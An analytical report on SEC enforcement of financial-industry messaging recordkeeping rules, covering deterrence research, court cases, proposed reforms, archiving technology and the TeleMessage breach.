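The p × L part of the model comes from deterrence theory, which criminologists developed to explain crime. According to the theory, people break fewer rules when punishment is more certain, severe and swift. Researchers have tested it many times on the related problem of employees ignoring their company's information security policy, for example by copying software or leaving a computer unlocked.

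*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) pooled 35 studies, with 10,547 observations, and correlated employees' beliefs about punishment with their compliance. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. For formal punishment, it was 0.33 for certainty, 0.29 for severity and 0.22 for speed, the last based on only four studies. Certainty could therefore account for about 11% of the variation in compliance and severity for about 8%, which are the squares of their correlations. Bankers who expect punishment probably do text less, but most of the difference between employees must come from something else.

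In the model, doubling p has the same effect as doubling L. Trang and Brendel's results neither confirm nor refute this, because the margins of error for certainty and severity overlap. Severity did have a stronger link to compliance in their studies of malicious or partly malicious behaviour (0.40) than in those of harmless intent (0.24). Harsher penalties may therefore deter a banker who is trying to help a client less than one who is hiding a trade. However, only one study in the first group dealt with plainly malicious behaviour.

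The correlation for certainty also varied with culture. It was 0.56 in countries where people more readily accept unequal authority, such as China and South Korea, and 0.29 in countries such as the US and Germany. The second group is the better guide to most of the banks that settled.

Other meta-analyses agree that punishment only partly explains compliance, but differ on how much. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, which covered 25 studies, found that rewards and punishment were both relatively weakly linked to compliance, and emphasised employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs. According to the *summary of prior studies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot found larger effects for detection and the severity of punishment, between 0.30 and 0.50.

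Of the 53 studies in that summary, 49 relied only on what employees said about themselves, and many asked what people intended to do or would do in an imaginary situation. A correlation also doesn't establish the cause, since conscientious people may both follow the rules and assume that their employer catches those who don't.

#### What happened when employers acted

Field studies avoid some of these problems. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) followed employees after their organisation began to monitor internet use. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing (personal web use at work), partly because employees worried about punishment. Four months later that effect had gone, but monitoring was still reducing the voluntary work employees did to help the organisation beyond their formal duties.

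Hensel and Kacprzak (2021), also covered in the summary, studied a company that punished employees for breaking its internet policy. Both the punished employees and their unpunished colleagues changed their behaviour for the remaining three months of data. The study had no control group, and it followed employees for less time than the four months after which monitoring had stopped working in Jiang and colleagues' study, so the two results do not prove that the effect of punishment lasts longer. They are consistent with the model, which multiplies the penalty by p. If employees learn that nobody acts on what the monitoring finds, p falls towards zero, and a severe penalty on paper then adds almost nothing.

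Web browsing for fun is an imperfect comparison for using WhatsApp at a bank, though. A banker who gives up WhatsApp may lose a client, which is a bigger loss than the little entertainment an employee misses by giving up online shopping.

#### Excuses, pressure and habit

The model assumes that people compare costs and benefits, but they may instead persuade themselves that the rule does not apply. Criminologists call this neutralisation. A banker might reason that the client needed an answer and that nobody was harmed. Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization*, found that once they accounted for such rationalisations, neither formal nor informal sanctions had a significant effect on employees' intention to break security policy. *From information security awareness to reasoned compliant action*, an online survey of 220 people, found neutralisation at least as important as the factors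 in a leading theory of planned behaviour.

People excuse breaking a rule more easily when everyone else breaks it too. In a scenario survey by Li and colleagues (2021), the certainty and severity of punishment had negligible effects on personal internet use at work. The summary suggests that employees did not expect serious consequences for something so common. A banker whose colleagues and managers all use WhatsApp has similar reason not to expect them.

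Work pressure also seems to matter. Posey and Shoss (2022), in *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, studied the self-reported stress and security policy compliance of more than 330 remote employees in various industries over ten working days. 67% broke a policy at least once, and on average people failed to comply in one of every 20 tasks, according to SoS-VO's *Research*, a summary of the study. They were significantly more likely to break rules deliberately on days when they felt more stress.

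The same employees also gave their reasons, which the settlements almost never record. In 85% of deliberate breaches, they said they wanted to do their own job better, get something they needed or help a colleague with work (Advisory Board, 2022). They reported wanting to cause harm in only 3%. People are unlikely to confess to malice in a survey, so 3% is probably too low, but dishonest answers would have to be very common to reverse the result. The more common motives are close to those of a banker answering a client. In the model, they fall under benefit and effort, which a harsher penalty does not change.

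Stress can fit the model too, since an awkward login takes more effort on a bad day. Habit is harder to fit, because if Long is right that many bankers answered clients by reflex, they weren't weighing their options when they replied. An interruption might help such people more than a threat. Glassman and colleagues (2015) used records of actual internet use to compare three parts of a filtering system, which blocked sites, set quotas and asked for confirmation. Asking for confirmation reduced cyberloafing most. Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge researchers to examine deterrence theory's basic assumptions directly in each setting. A good one to start with would be the assumption that employees make a conscious choice.

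The study closest to the WhatsApp problem is a survey by Silic and colleagues (2017) about shadow IT, technology that staff use at work without their employer's approval. Formal sanctions, informal sanctions and shame all failed to deter people from intending to use it. The survey measured intentions at one point in time and did not study bankers, who might take a credible threat more seriously because they have large bonuses at stake. But staff usually use unapproved software to get work done, and the threat of punishment does not remove that need.

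## Could a firm have complied with the rules?

An American broker-dealer breaks Rule 17a-4 each time it fails to keep a message the rule covers, and no ban or threat of punishment stops every employee from using unapproved channels. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 1,000 bankers who each send 20 business messages a day, and all but one in 10,000 of those messages go through the approved channel. Most managers would call that excellent, but the firm would still fail to keep two messages a day, or about 500 a year, and each one would break the rule.

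Trade associations and two SEC commissioners argued that no real firm could meet this standard. Their best example was Qatalyst Partners, a San Francisco investment bank that settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty.

### What Qatalyst had tried

The SEC's *In the Matter of Qatalyst Partners LP* (2024) describes a firm's sixteen-year effort to keep records of its business messages. In 2008 Qatalyst told staff not to use unapproved messaging for business, and it repeated this in mandatory training at least once a year. From 2015 it required staff to promptly forward to the firm any business message they received on an unapproved app. In 2017 it introduced a way to text that saved copies, and in 2020 it required everyone to have a work phone that stored messages with business contacts and kept personal ones separate. It also began recording Slack messages that year and LinkedIn messages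 in 2022.

Qatalyst's compliance staff also read a random sample of messages on the approved channels, and employees attested every year that they were following the policy. Between 2012 and 2023 the firm censured and fined at least 17 people, at all levels of seniority, for breaking its rules on electronic messages.

After the SEC began fining other firms, Qatalyst collected messages from a sample of its staff. It found that several people, including senior leaders, had discussed business off-channel since at least 2021, and it reported this to the SEC in March 2024. The SEC found that the firm had failed to keep required records. It also found that Qatalyst had failed to supervise its staff reasonably, because it did not have enough monitoring to ensure that its policies "were always being followed".

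Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda objected to the word "always". In their dissent, quoted in Radical Compliance's *Another Take on Messaging Apps*, they wrote that the SEC's finding "equates reasonableness with perfection" and that firms did not appear to have "an achievable path to compliance". Morgan Lewis points out that the SEC never said in its order what more Qatalyst should have done.

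The commissioners are right about the supervision charge. The law requires reasonable supervision, so a firm should be able to comply even if a few employees evade it. A firm like that would fail a test of whether staff always obey. The commissioners' argument is weaker against the recordkeeping charge. Rule 17a-4 has no reasonableness test for the SEC to misapply, so their objection there is to the rule itself.

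In its October 2025 letter to the SEC, SIFMA made the broader complaint that the enforcement staff applied strict liability, which means holding a firm responsible however careful it has been, and gave no credit for good-faith efforts to prevent off-channel messages. The first accusation fits the Qatalyst case, but the second doesn't, because the SEC waived the penalty partly for what Qatalyst had done before it discovered the violations. The Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute (ICI) want a defence for firms with reasonable procedures and object to the size of the fines. In *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), ICI's president, Eric Pan, called the penalties in cases against asset managers "vastly disproportionate".

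A firm could not easily predict how much credit it would get. The day before the Qatalyst settlement, the SEC announced one with Atom Investors, an adviser whose senior managers had been among those using unapproved channels. In 2021, Atom had told SEC staff that it could not produce some messages they wanted for an investigation of someone else. Atom paid nothing and, unlike Qatalyst, did not have to admit the findings. Morgan Lewis found no explanation in the order for why Atom did better than other firms that had reported themselves.

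So even a very careful firm could break the rule, but few of the fined firms were like Qatalyst. Qatalyst found off-channel business messages from several people in its sample, whereas at Goldman everyone sampled had sent or received them. Neither firm could have complied perfectly, but Goldman could have come much closer.

### Texts and phone calls

Peirce and Uyeda also asked whether the SEC should stop capturing "the modern-day equivalent of oral chatter". This is SIFMA's argument that many texts replaced phone calls that nobody had to record. Choe and Patrone, two lawyers at Milbank, report that some industry observers went further and complained that the SEC had effectively turned every hallway conversation into a record. According to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry*, Peirce told a SIFMA seminar in 2026 that the recordkeeping rules "do need to be looked at" because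 people now capture so much oral conversation in writing.

Regulators could treat texts and calls alike by requiring firms to record both or neither. The FCA makes British firms record both. One practical reason to treat them differently is that someone has to set up equipment to record a call, while a text is already in writing when it arrives.

The comparison also does not establish that firms could not comply. A banker who wanted a quick, unrecorded conversation with a client could have phoned. Incoming texts are a harder problem, because the rule covers messages that a firm receives, and no firm can stop a client from texting a banker's personal number. Qatalyst told its staff to forward such texts and not to reply with anything of substance. Based on the messages that the SEC examined, staff appear to have mostly followed the instruction to forward them.

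### Why the SEC enforced the rule anyway

Regulators learn about much misconduct by reading what people wrote at the time. In 2001 guidance that it later quoted in its Qatalyst order, the SEC called preserved records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with the securities laws.

In the JonesTrading case of 2020, for example, SEC staff conducting an unrelated investigation obtained records indicating that the firm's representatives had exchanged texts with the subject of that investigation. The staff knew to ask for the texts only because of those records. When they asked, JonesTrading could not supply them, according to McDermott's *SEC Sanctions a Registered Broker-Dealer for Text Message Recordkeeping Failures*.

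The same case weakens the complaint that the SEC took firms by surprise. Choe and Patrone write that the SEC began applying the rules to all electronic messages in 2021, but JonesTrading had settled over text messages in 2020. Firms had much less warning of how large the fines might be. The SEC (2020) fined JonesTrading $100,000, and fifteen months later it fined JPMorgan, a vastly larger firm, 1,250 times as much.

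Many firms could also have improved by making their managers follow the policy. JPMorgan's supervisors broke the ban they were meant to enforce, and neither an ambiguous rule nor a shortage of software explains why. When the SEC announced the Qatalyst settlement, it said supervisors and senior managers had taken part in the failures at the other firms too. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said large penalties might follow where missing messages could compromise a firm's answers to subpoenas.

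### SEC v. Arete

Nearly every firm settled, so judges had few chances to interpret the rule. Arete Wealth Management, a Chicago broker-dealer, fought the charge, and in late February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss it.

The SEC (2025) alleges that three of Arete's sales representatives persuaded dozens of customers to buy shares in Zona Energy, a sham oil and gas company, without Arete's approval. Two of them allegedly told customers not to write to their Arete email accounts, and all three used outside accounts to discuss Zona. Customers and other investors the three had solicited put in more than $8.5 million and lost nearly all of it. When FINRA later asked about Zona, Arete's chief compliance officer replied that the firm had no business records of its clients' investments in the company.

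The charge against the broker-dealer concerned only its records. According to the complaint, its chief executive texted the three representatives, the compliance chief and the finance chief about 1,380 times between September 2018 and July 2023. He invited a new representative to text him "24/7", although one of the three representatives testified that Arete's policy on texting was "that you can't". The chief executive's phone automatically deleted messages until about May 2024, even though SEC staff had asked the firm for documents in July 2020 and subpoenaed it in February 2023.

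Arete argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that the SEC had never given fair notice of what it meant. The judge disagreed and, as Choe and Patrone report, could hardly imagine what "as such" might mean other than a firm's work as a broker-dealer. The judge found that the texts dealt with customer solicitations, investments, approvals and fundraising, all of which were plainly part of the business. Arete had also cited the dissent in Qatalyst, but the judge replied that the dissenting commissioners wanted the rules changed and that, for now, the rules applied as written.

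The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming that the alleged facts were true and asking only whether they would break the law. The ruling therefore does not establish what happened at Arete. Other courts also do not have to follow it. The judge had easy examples to work with, and a court that can easily classify a text about raising money from customers might still struggle with one about who is bringing the slides.

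Arete was also a poor test of the complaint about strict liability, because it was nearly the opposite of Qatalyst. Qatalyst told its staff not to put personal phone numbers in their email signatures, while Arete's own chief compliance officer, the SEC alleges, was still including one in March 2024. The ruling rejects the claim that nobody could understand the rule, at least for messages central to the business. It leaves open whether a firm that understood the rule and tried hard to follow it should still be liable for each message it missed.

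The ruling may matter more to individual employees. The judge allowed a charge that the representatives had aided and abetted the firm's violation. They knew about the texting ban, and the judge inferred from this that they also knew Arete would not keep the messages. Choe and Patrone warn that courts could extend this reasoning to any decision to move a conversation off-channel. But the judge dismissed a separate theory that two of the representatives had committed securities fraud by hiding their conduct in this way.

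The SEC's new leadership has disowned the wider campaign, but it kept the recordkeeping charge when it amended the complaint in April 2025. It seems to care more about missing records when they accompany an alleged fraud, although the rule makes no such distinction.

### Apex Clearing's appeal

Apex Clearing, a broker-dealer, took a different complaint to an appeals court. It settled in August 2024 and agreed to undertakings, the remedial steps that a firm promises in a settlement. A broker-dealer that is ordered to comply with undertakings must also reapply for its FINRA membership and then accept closer supervision. In January 2025 the SEC settled with another group of firms, including three broker-dealers, and did not order them to comply with undertakings. Apex asked for the same terms.

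The SEC refused to reopen Apex's settlement by two votes to one in April 2025, with Peirce dissenting, and the Fifth Circuit denied Apex's petition on 25 August 2026. *Apex Clearing Corporation versus Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) accepts that the later firms got better terms and describes them as lucky, but holds that this is not enough reason to reopen a settlement. The court wrote that an agency cannot use a settlement to punish its enemies unless they consent, and that Apex had consented.

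The decision resolves very little about recordkeeping. Apex did not ask the court to decide which messages a firm must keep or how hard it must try to keep them, and the court chose not to publish the opinion as a precedent. The main lesson for other firms is that they can't count on undoing a settlement if the SEC later becomes more lenient.

### The cost of keeping too much

A firm that risks a fine for each message it wrongly discards has a reason to keep everything, including messages that no rule requires it to keep. In May 2026 SIFMA sent survey figures to the SEC to show how common this over-retention had become. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) describes the surveys as small and informal and does not give the number of respondents. SIFMA was also using the figures to argue for lighter rules.

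Large firms reported keeping 28 million messages on a typical weekday, although the letter doesn't make clear whether the figure is for one firm or several combined. SIFMA says that large firms may therefore be keeping "over 1 trillion" messages a year. That is about 140 times too high, because 28 million messages a day over roughly 250 working days comes to 7 billion.

Broker-dealers, including those also registered as advisers, reported spending between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage. Firms used from three to more than 50 outside vendors to capture messages. One large firm estimated that the internal work took 42,320 hours a year, about as much as 21 full-time employees work.

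These sums are substantial, but small per message. If the firm with the $37 million bill also kept 28 million messages a day, it would be paying about half a cent to store each one. A small firm could find its bill harder to absorb, because it has fewer employees and less revenue to spread fixed costs across.

In the survey, 44% of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they did not need to keep, even where they had a policy on destroying documents. SIFMA attributes this to ambiguous rules and fear of enforcement. That is plausible, but firms also keep old messages because of lawsuits or because nobody has got round to deleting them, and the published results do not separate these reasons.

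Keeping too many records is also a different failure from the one that led to the fines. A bank can store every email and calendar reminder for a decade and still have no copy of its bankers' WhatsApp messages. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the rules are expensive and that firms cannot tell which records they cover, but not that firms were unable to keep their managing directors off WhatsApp.

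### What the proposed reforms would give up

SIFMA wants the SEC to change which messages firms must keep, how long they must keep them, and what happens if they lose one.

Its draft of Rule 17a-4 replaces "business as such" with a list of activities, such as underwriting and trading securities. A broker-dealer would have to keep messages about these activities that its registered staff (those licensed to deal in securities) exchange with customers or other firms. It would have to keep internal messages only if they were sent to more than one registered person. The table applies the draft to messages that might accompany a bond sale.

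| Message | Current rule | SIFMA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A client texts a banker to ask whether the morning's price still holds | Keep | Keep |
| The banker accepts by reacting with a thumbs-up | Probably keep | No need to keep |
| The banker texts the head of the desk privately to get the trade approved | Keep | No need to keep |
| The banker asks for approval in a group chat of registered colleagues | Keep | Keep |
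| An assistant who does not need to be registered texts the client about the trade | Keep | No need to keep |
| The banker texts a client, "Running five minutes late" | Unclear | No need to keep |

The last row is an easy improvement, because investigators don't need messages saying that a banker is late. The exemption for private messages between colleagues is riskier, because a trader and a boss who wanted no record could leave everyone else out of the chat. At least three of the SEC's examples in the Arete complaint are exchanges between two people at the firm, including one in which two representatives discussed whether Arete had approved certain investments for sale. Under SIFMA's draft, Arete would not have had to keep those texts.

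The exemption for emojis could also let firms discard important evidence. Sometimes a thumbs-up means only that someone has read a message, but it can also be the only record that they agreed to it. The SEC could exempt reactions in general and still require firms to keep those that accept an order or approve a trade.

In return, firms would save money. Respondents to SIFMA's survey estimated that keeping only messages to and from registered people would reduce what they store by 15% to 45%. The largest firm in the survey expected to save between $3.5 million and $5.5 million a year.

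SIFMA's second reform is a safe harbour, under which a firm would not violate the rule if it had "established and maintained" policies reasonably designed to keep the required messages. Losing a message would not create a presumption that the policies were inadequate. This would answer Peirce and Uyeda's objection, and the 500 missing messages in the invented example would no longer be violations in themselves. But the SEC would have to prove that a firm's policies were unreasonable, which takes more work than proving that a message is missing.

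The draft wording may also protect firms that do not deserve it. JPMorgan had a written ban and reminded its staff about it, so its lawyers could have argued that the policy was reasonably designed and that the supervisors had failed to follow it. The SEC would presumably have answered that a firm does not "maintain" a policy its own managers ignore. The existing defence for advisers accused of poor supervision avoids this argument, because it does not apply if the supervisor had good reason to think staff were ignoring the procedures. The SEC could add the same condition to a safe harbour for records. Qatalyst, which looked for violations and punished them, would then have a good chance of qualifying, while JPMorgan would have very little chance.

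The third reform, a three-year retention period for everyone, would mainly affect advisers, who must now keep messages for five years from the end of the fiscal year. SIFMA says three years has given regulators ample time and that firms registered as both brokers and advisers cannot practically separate the two sets of messages. Advisers in its survey said the change could save up to half their annual costs. Peirce has also said the difference between the two rules is worth examining, according to Mondaq.

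Regulators would lose some older evidence under SIFMA's proposal. Suppose an adviser whose fiscal year is the calendar year sent a client a recommendation in January 2019. The current rule requires the adviser to keep that message until the end of 2024, but the proposal would let the adviser delete it in January 2022. If a subpoena arrived in February 2023, as Arete's did, only the current rule would have required the adviser to still have the message. This risk already exists with broker-dealers, which must keep messages for only three years. No trade association is asking for it, but the SEC could remove the mismatch just as well by requiring everyone to keep messages for five years.

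The SEC had planned to issue its own proposals for both rules in October 2026. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the proposal for broker-dealers would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". It is unclear whether the SEC had published either proposal by early December. If it removes the phrase without adding a narrower definition, broker-dealers could have to keep more messages than they do now.

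## Which technical measures got messages recorded?

No matter how the SEC rewrites its rules, a firm that lets staff text clients will still have to get each message from a phone into its archive. If a client texts to ask whether the bank will still sell a block of bonds at the morning's price, the bank can record the message with a company phone, a work number on the banker's own phone, a recorded version of WhatsApp, or a procedure for handing the message in afterwards. These methods differ mainly in how much the banker and the client have to do.

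### Company phones

With this design, the bank owns the phone and the client texts that phone's number. The mobile network operator can copy each text as it crosses the network, or software on the phone can copy it on arrival. The archive stores the copy along with the sender, the recipient and the time. The banker only has to carry and use the phone.

A mobile operator can copy ordinary texts because it can read them, but it can't read WhatsApp or Apple iMessage messages, which are encrypted when they cross its network. A bank that relies on its operator to record messages must therefore block those apps on company phones or record their messages another way.

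The bank also misses anything on the banker's personal phone. The banker has to carry two phones and persuade the client, who may have had the personal number for years, to use the new one.

Most of the eleven wholesale banks in the FCA's 2025 review gave company phones to client-facing staff, although British rules do not require this. Some offered them broadly, and others only to certain client-facing or dealing roles. Some chose brightly coloured phones that were easy to spot on a trading floor. The surveillance managers the FCA interviewed preferred company phones because they gave the bank more control and made its expectations clear to staff. The FCA did not test whether banks with company phones left fewer messages unrecorded, so the evidence is the opinion of managers who know the problem well but whose own job the phones make easier.

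### A work number on a personal phone

A bank can install an app that adds a work number to the banker's own phone, which avoids buying a second one. When a client texts that number, the message goes to the app provider's servers, which pass it to the banker's phone and send a copy to the archive. The banker's reply goes back the same way. The client sees an ordinary text and doesn't have to install anything.

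Some banks instead set up a managed area on employees' personal phones that keeps approved work apps separate from private messages and photos. The bank can control and record what happens in that area without seeing the rest of the phone.

Both versions capture only what passes through the work app. The banker has two messaging apps and has to open the right one every time. A client who has both numbers may also pick the wrong one.

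An app can record messages only if staff use it, so a bank needs to know whether they do. The most comprehensive internal reports that the FCA saw at large banks tracked whether people had activated their work devices, including personal phones set up for work, and how much they used them.

### Recorded WhatsApp

Some clients won't switch from WhatsApp or Signal to ordinary texts. Both apps use end-to-end encryption, which means only the devices in a conversation can read it. Neither the network operator nor WhatsApp can give the bank a copy of the messages, so the bank has to make one at its own end.

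Vendors can record messages in several ways. They can give the banker a business account that runs on servers working for the bank. Those servers receive the client's message and archive it before displaying it to the banker. Vendors can also link the archive to the banker's account as an extra device, as people do with a laptop, so that it receives the same messages as the phone. Or they can replace the banker's app with a modified copy that looks like the original but also sends every message to the archive.

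In each case the client can keep using ordinary WhatsApp instead of having to install the same approved app as the banker. This makes the recorded channel nearly as easy for the banker to use as the unrecorded one.

The bank still records only the accounts it has connected. A banker can open another account on a second phone or suggest moving the conversation to Telegram. A product that records text may not record voice calls, so the bank must check each feature before permitting it. Some banks in the FCA's review already had surveillance systems that could handle voice notes and video messages.

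### Handing messages in

None of these systems stops a client from texting a banker's personal number. When that happens, the banker can send a screenshot to the compliance department and reply on an approved channel. The archive then has both the client's text and the reply, although the text is added late.

Like any forwarding rule, this procedure depends on staff handing messages in. Bankers must do more than under the automatic designs, because they have to remember the rule, do extra work and draw the compliance department's attention to a conversation it would otherwise never have seen. A screenshot can also leave out earlier messages, or the fact that someone edited one.

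Some banks in the FCA's review had made it easier to submit such messages. Some had opened a helpline for questions about off-channel communications and covered the common ones in training. Banks also tried to reduce off-channel messages by banning staff from listing personal numbers in directories and out-of-office replies. Some updated their device policies to cover smartwatches, since bankers can now use them to reply to clients.

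### Looking for gaps without reading private phones

A bank's archive may contain clues that a conversation has continued elsewhere. Suppose a client emails about some bonds and the banker answers, "I'll WhatsApp you." The next recorded email, an hour later, confirms the trade. They agreed a price in between, but the archive has no record of that conversation.

Surveillance software can search for such phrases using a lexicon, a list of words and expressions that trigger an alert for a person to review. Banks in the FCA's review had added the names of newer apps and terms that suggest "channel hopping", a switch from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. Their lexicons also covered emojis and GIFs. Some banks combined these lists with software that analyses language more generally, and were exploring AI to filter out false alerts, such as those triggered by a promise to WhatsApp a colleague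 about dinner.

A lexicon can detect a move to an unrecorded channel only if someone mentions the move on a recorded one. If the client texts the banker's personal phone, there is no phrase for the bank's systems to detect.

Two of the eleven banks looked for staff who used approved apps much less than their peers. In a team of ten bankers with similar clients, for example, nine might each send between 150 and 250 messages a week on the approved app while the tenth sends 12. The tenth may be on holiday or prefer the phone, but may also be talking to clients on WhatsApp, so the bank has a reason to ask.

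Comparing colleagues in this way works badly when the whole team has moved to an unapproved app. The head of Bank of America's swaps desk had his traders join a Signal chat, so everyone's use of approved channels might have fallen together, and no single trader would have stood out. Comparing the desk with its own past or with similar desks would have been more likely to reveal the change. A careful trader could defeat either comparison by sending plenty of routine messages on the approved app and only the sensitive ones elsewhere.

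The FCA did not publish how many off-channel conversations the two banks found or how many innocent people they questioned, so the method's accuracy is unknown. It costs little for a bank that already has the usage data, and it intrudes less than searching phones.

### Google's chats and the power of a default

A system that can record messages may keep them automatically or only when a user asks. Google's internal chats are the best-documented example of letting staff decide which messages to keep. Google is not a broker-dealer and has no general duty to keep its business messages, but like any company, it must preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

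From 2008, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone turned on a setting called "history", according to JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions*. The US Justice Department, which sued Google over its search business in October 2020, told the court that Google generally kept chats for 30 days to 18 months if history was on. The department also cited an internal Google document as evidence that the company knew staff often went "off the record" to discuss sensitive topics. The daily deletions continued until 8 February 2023, more than two years into the lawsuit.

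When Google put employees under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, it kept all their emails but left them to decide which chats to save. The weakness of this arrangement became clear in a separate case that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over Google's app store. The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google's assertion that chats should have been treated* (2023) describes testimony by Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer. Epic's lawyer suggested that Google had turned chat history on by default because it "got caught". Walker replied that Google had done so after finding that employees were not following its directions.

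Walker's answer is strong evidence against letting employees choose which chats to keep, because it comes from the company that had relied on that approach. Chats still disappeared even though these employees had instructions from their lawyers, a button for saving chats and a legal duty to preserve evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) took a harsher view of the company itself. It restated the finding it had made after a hearing with witnesses and documents, that Google had willfully failed to preserve relevant business messages.

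The judge in the search case, Amit Mehta, also criticized Google. The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) quotes his finding that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". Still, he imposed no sanctions because, as JD Supra explains, he had enough evidence of an antitrust violation without the chats, and the claims did not depend on Google's intent. He warned that declining to impose sanctions did not mean he condoned the deletions.

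Mehta's finding also makes it harder to measure the effect of the default alone. Google's staff had learned to be careful about what they put in writing, so some of them probably left history off on purpose. At a company without that training, more people might have remembered to save their chats. But at any company that lets staff choose, the people with the most to hide decide whether to keep the evidence, so the lost messages are unlikely to be a random sample.

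#### What Google changed

Google turned history on by default in 2023. Its parent company later made a more detailed commitment, when it settled with shareholders who had sued its directors and officers over alleged anticompetitive practices. Alphabet (2025) agreed to maintain policies, processes or technical tools reasonably designed to do the following for at least four years:

- override the "history off" setting whenever someone in the conversation is on legal hold
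- suspend routine deletion of that person's chats for as long as the hold lasts
- automatically preserve the original text of a message, along with any edited or deleted versions

The last measure keeps text that an ordinary archive can lose. If a banker writes "yes, at this morning's price" and a minute later changes it to "let me check", a system that keeps only the final version has no record that the banker agreed.

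Google changed its chat policy before the settlement, according to Alphabet's *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025). It made the change after the shareholders sued in December 2021, while Alphabet was discussing the matter with them. Google was also facing the Justice Department and Epic at the time, so it is unclear which case led to the change. The settlement makes the policy harder to abandon. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the court issued its final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce the agreement. Alphabet and its directors admitted no wrongdoing.

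The search case added a narrower duty. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires a Google compliance officer to ensure that the company keeps all relevant documents, in any medium, about the judgment and complaints under it. This doesn't cover most of Google's chats, which are about other things.

A bank could not comply with the recordkeeping rules by copying Google's settlement terms, because those protections start only with a legal hold, and a broker-dealer has to keep messages before anyone knows whether they will matter. Suppose two bankers discuss a bond's price in a chat that deletes itself after a day, and the client complains on the third day. A hold issued that afternoon would save their later messages, but the chat about the bond would already be gone.

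### Outages, missing data and bad transcripts

A system that keeps everything by default can still lose messages if the technology fails. Banks told the FCA that they had trouble with outages, late or missing data, and reconciliation, which means checking that the archive contains everything it should. If the messaging service counts 10,000 messages in a day and the archive has 9,940, the bank knows that 60 are missing and can look for them. If the bank has no second count, or both counts come from the same faulty vendor, it may not notice the loss until someone asks for one of the missing messages.

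Some banks had prepared backups for recording messages while their main system was down. A bank without a backup must either stop conversations with clients or let them continue unrecorded.

The largely inaccurate transcription service in the FCA's review was a different kind of failure, because the bank may still have had the audio. But reviewers who search transcripts for suspicious phrases won't find the ones that the software transcribed wrongly, so the bank will appear to be monitoring calls that it hardly monitors.

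Firms that use many systems have more places for such errors to occur. *Theta Lake survey* (English, 2025) covers 500 IT and compliance leaders in financial services. Of their firms, 82% used four or more communication platforms, and most relied on at least three vendors or repositories for recording, archiving and supervision. Some 37% had gaps in searching records, up from 31% a year earlier, and 62% had difficulty reconstructing conversations that moved between tools.

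Theta Lake, where English is a director, sells software for governing communications, so it gains if compliance managers believe their current tools don't work well together. The FCA's banks described similar problems with vendors, which makes the general complaint credible. The percentages are less reliable, because a "gap" could mean anything from one lost file to a month of missing messages.

### TeleMessage

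An archive also creates a security risk, because it holds a second copy of messages that people may have wanted to keep private. In May 2025, hackers broke into TeleMessage, which sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram that archived the messages users sent. Smarsh, a compliance software company, had bought TeleMessage the year before, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The TeleMessage Breach*. TeleMessage's version of Signal had become widely known because Michael Waltz, then the US national security adviser, had used it.

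One hacker obtained government officials' names and contact details, login details for TeleMessage's internal systems and indications of which companies were customers, according to Axios' *Signal archiving tool Trump officials used suspends services after hack claims* (2025). Bitdefender reports that the stolen data also included the contents of some messages, though not those of cabinet members. Some of the data related to US Customs and Border Protection, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Scotiabank, whose brokerage arm had paid penalties to US regulators two years earlier for failing to keep its staff's messages.

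Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked material, then released 410 gigabytes of the stolen data, including chat logs, according to Daily Security Review's *TeleMessage Breach Exposes U.S. Government Messaging Data, 410GB Archive Published by DDoSecrets*. Information Security Buzz reports that the US government's cybersecurity agency told government users to stop using TeleMessage unless they had specific protections in place, and that Customs and Border Protection disabled it.

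Smarsh suspended all of TeleMessage's services while it investigated, according to Nextgov's *Signal clone used by Waltz to archive messages suspends services after reported* (2025). Customers who depended on the service for recordkeeping therefore also lost their staff's recorded channel. A banker whose recorded app stops working still has the ordinary, unrecorded version on a personal phone.

In a letter that 404 Media quotes, Senator Ron Wyden demanded an investigation and criticised the practice of decrypting officials' messages and copying them to the company's systems. Banks can't avoid some copying, because they need a readable archive to give regulators the records they ask for. But the vendor doesn't need to read the copies. A phone can encrypt each copy before sending it, using a key that only the bank holds, so that someone who breaks into the vendor's servers gets unreadable data.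 The vendor then can't search the messages for the bank, so the bank has to search them on its own systems.

The TeleMessage breach shows how much a single failure can expose when many organisations use the same vendor. Keeping unneeded messages also increases the amount that can be stolen, a risk that SIFMA's storage figures leave out. One breach doesn't establish how often archives leak, and TeleMessage may have been unusually careless.

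### Bans and approved alternatives

The only direct comparisons of bans with approved alternatives are vendor surveys, in which compliance staff report what their firms do and whether they think it works. The surveys don't measure how many messages went unrecorded under either policy.

The longest series of surveys comes from Global Relay, which sells archiving. In its 2025 survey, 40.4% of firms banned some communication channels (Global Relay, 2025). A year later the share was 66%, according to *Channel Bans Reach Four-Year High as Financial Services Firms Reassess Communications Compliance* (Global Relay, 2026).

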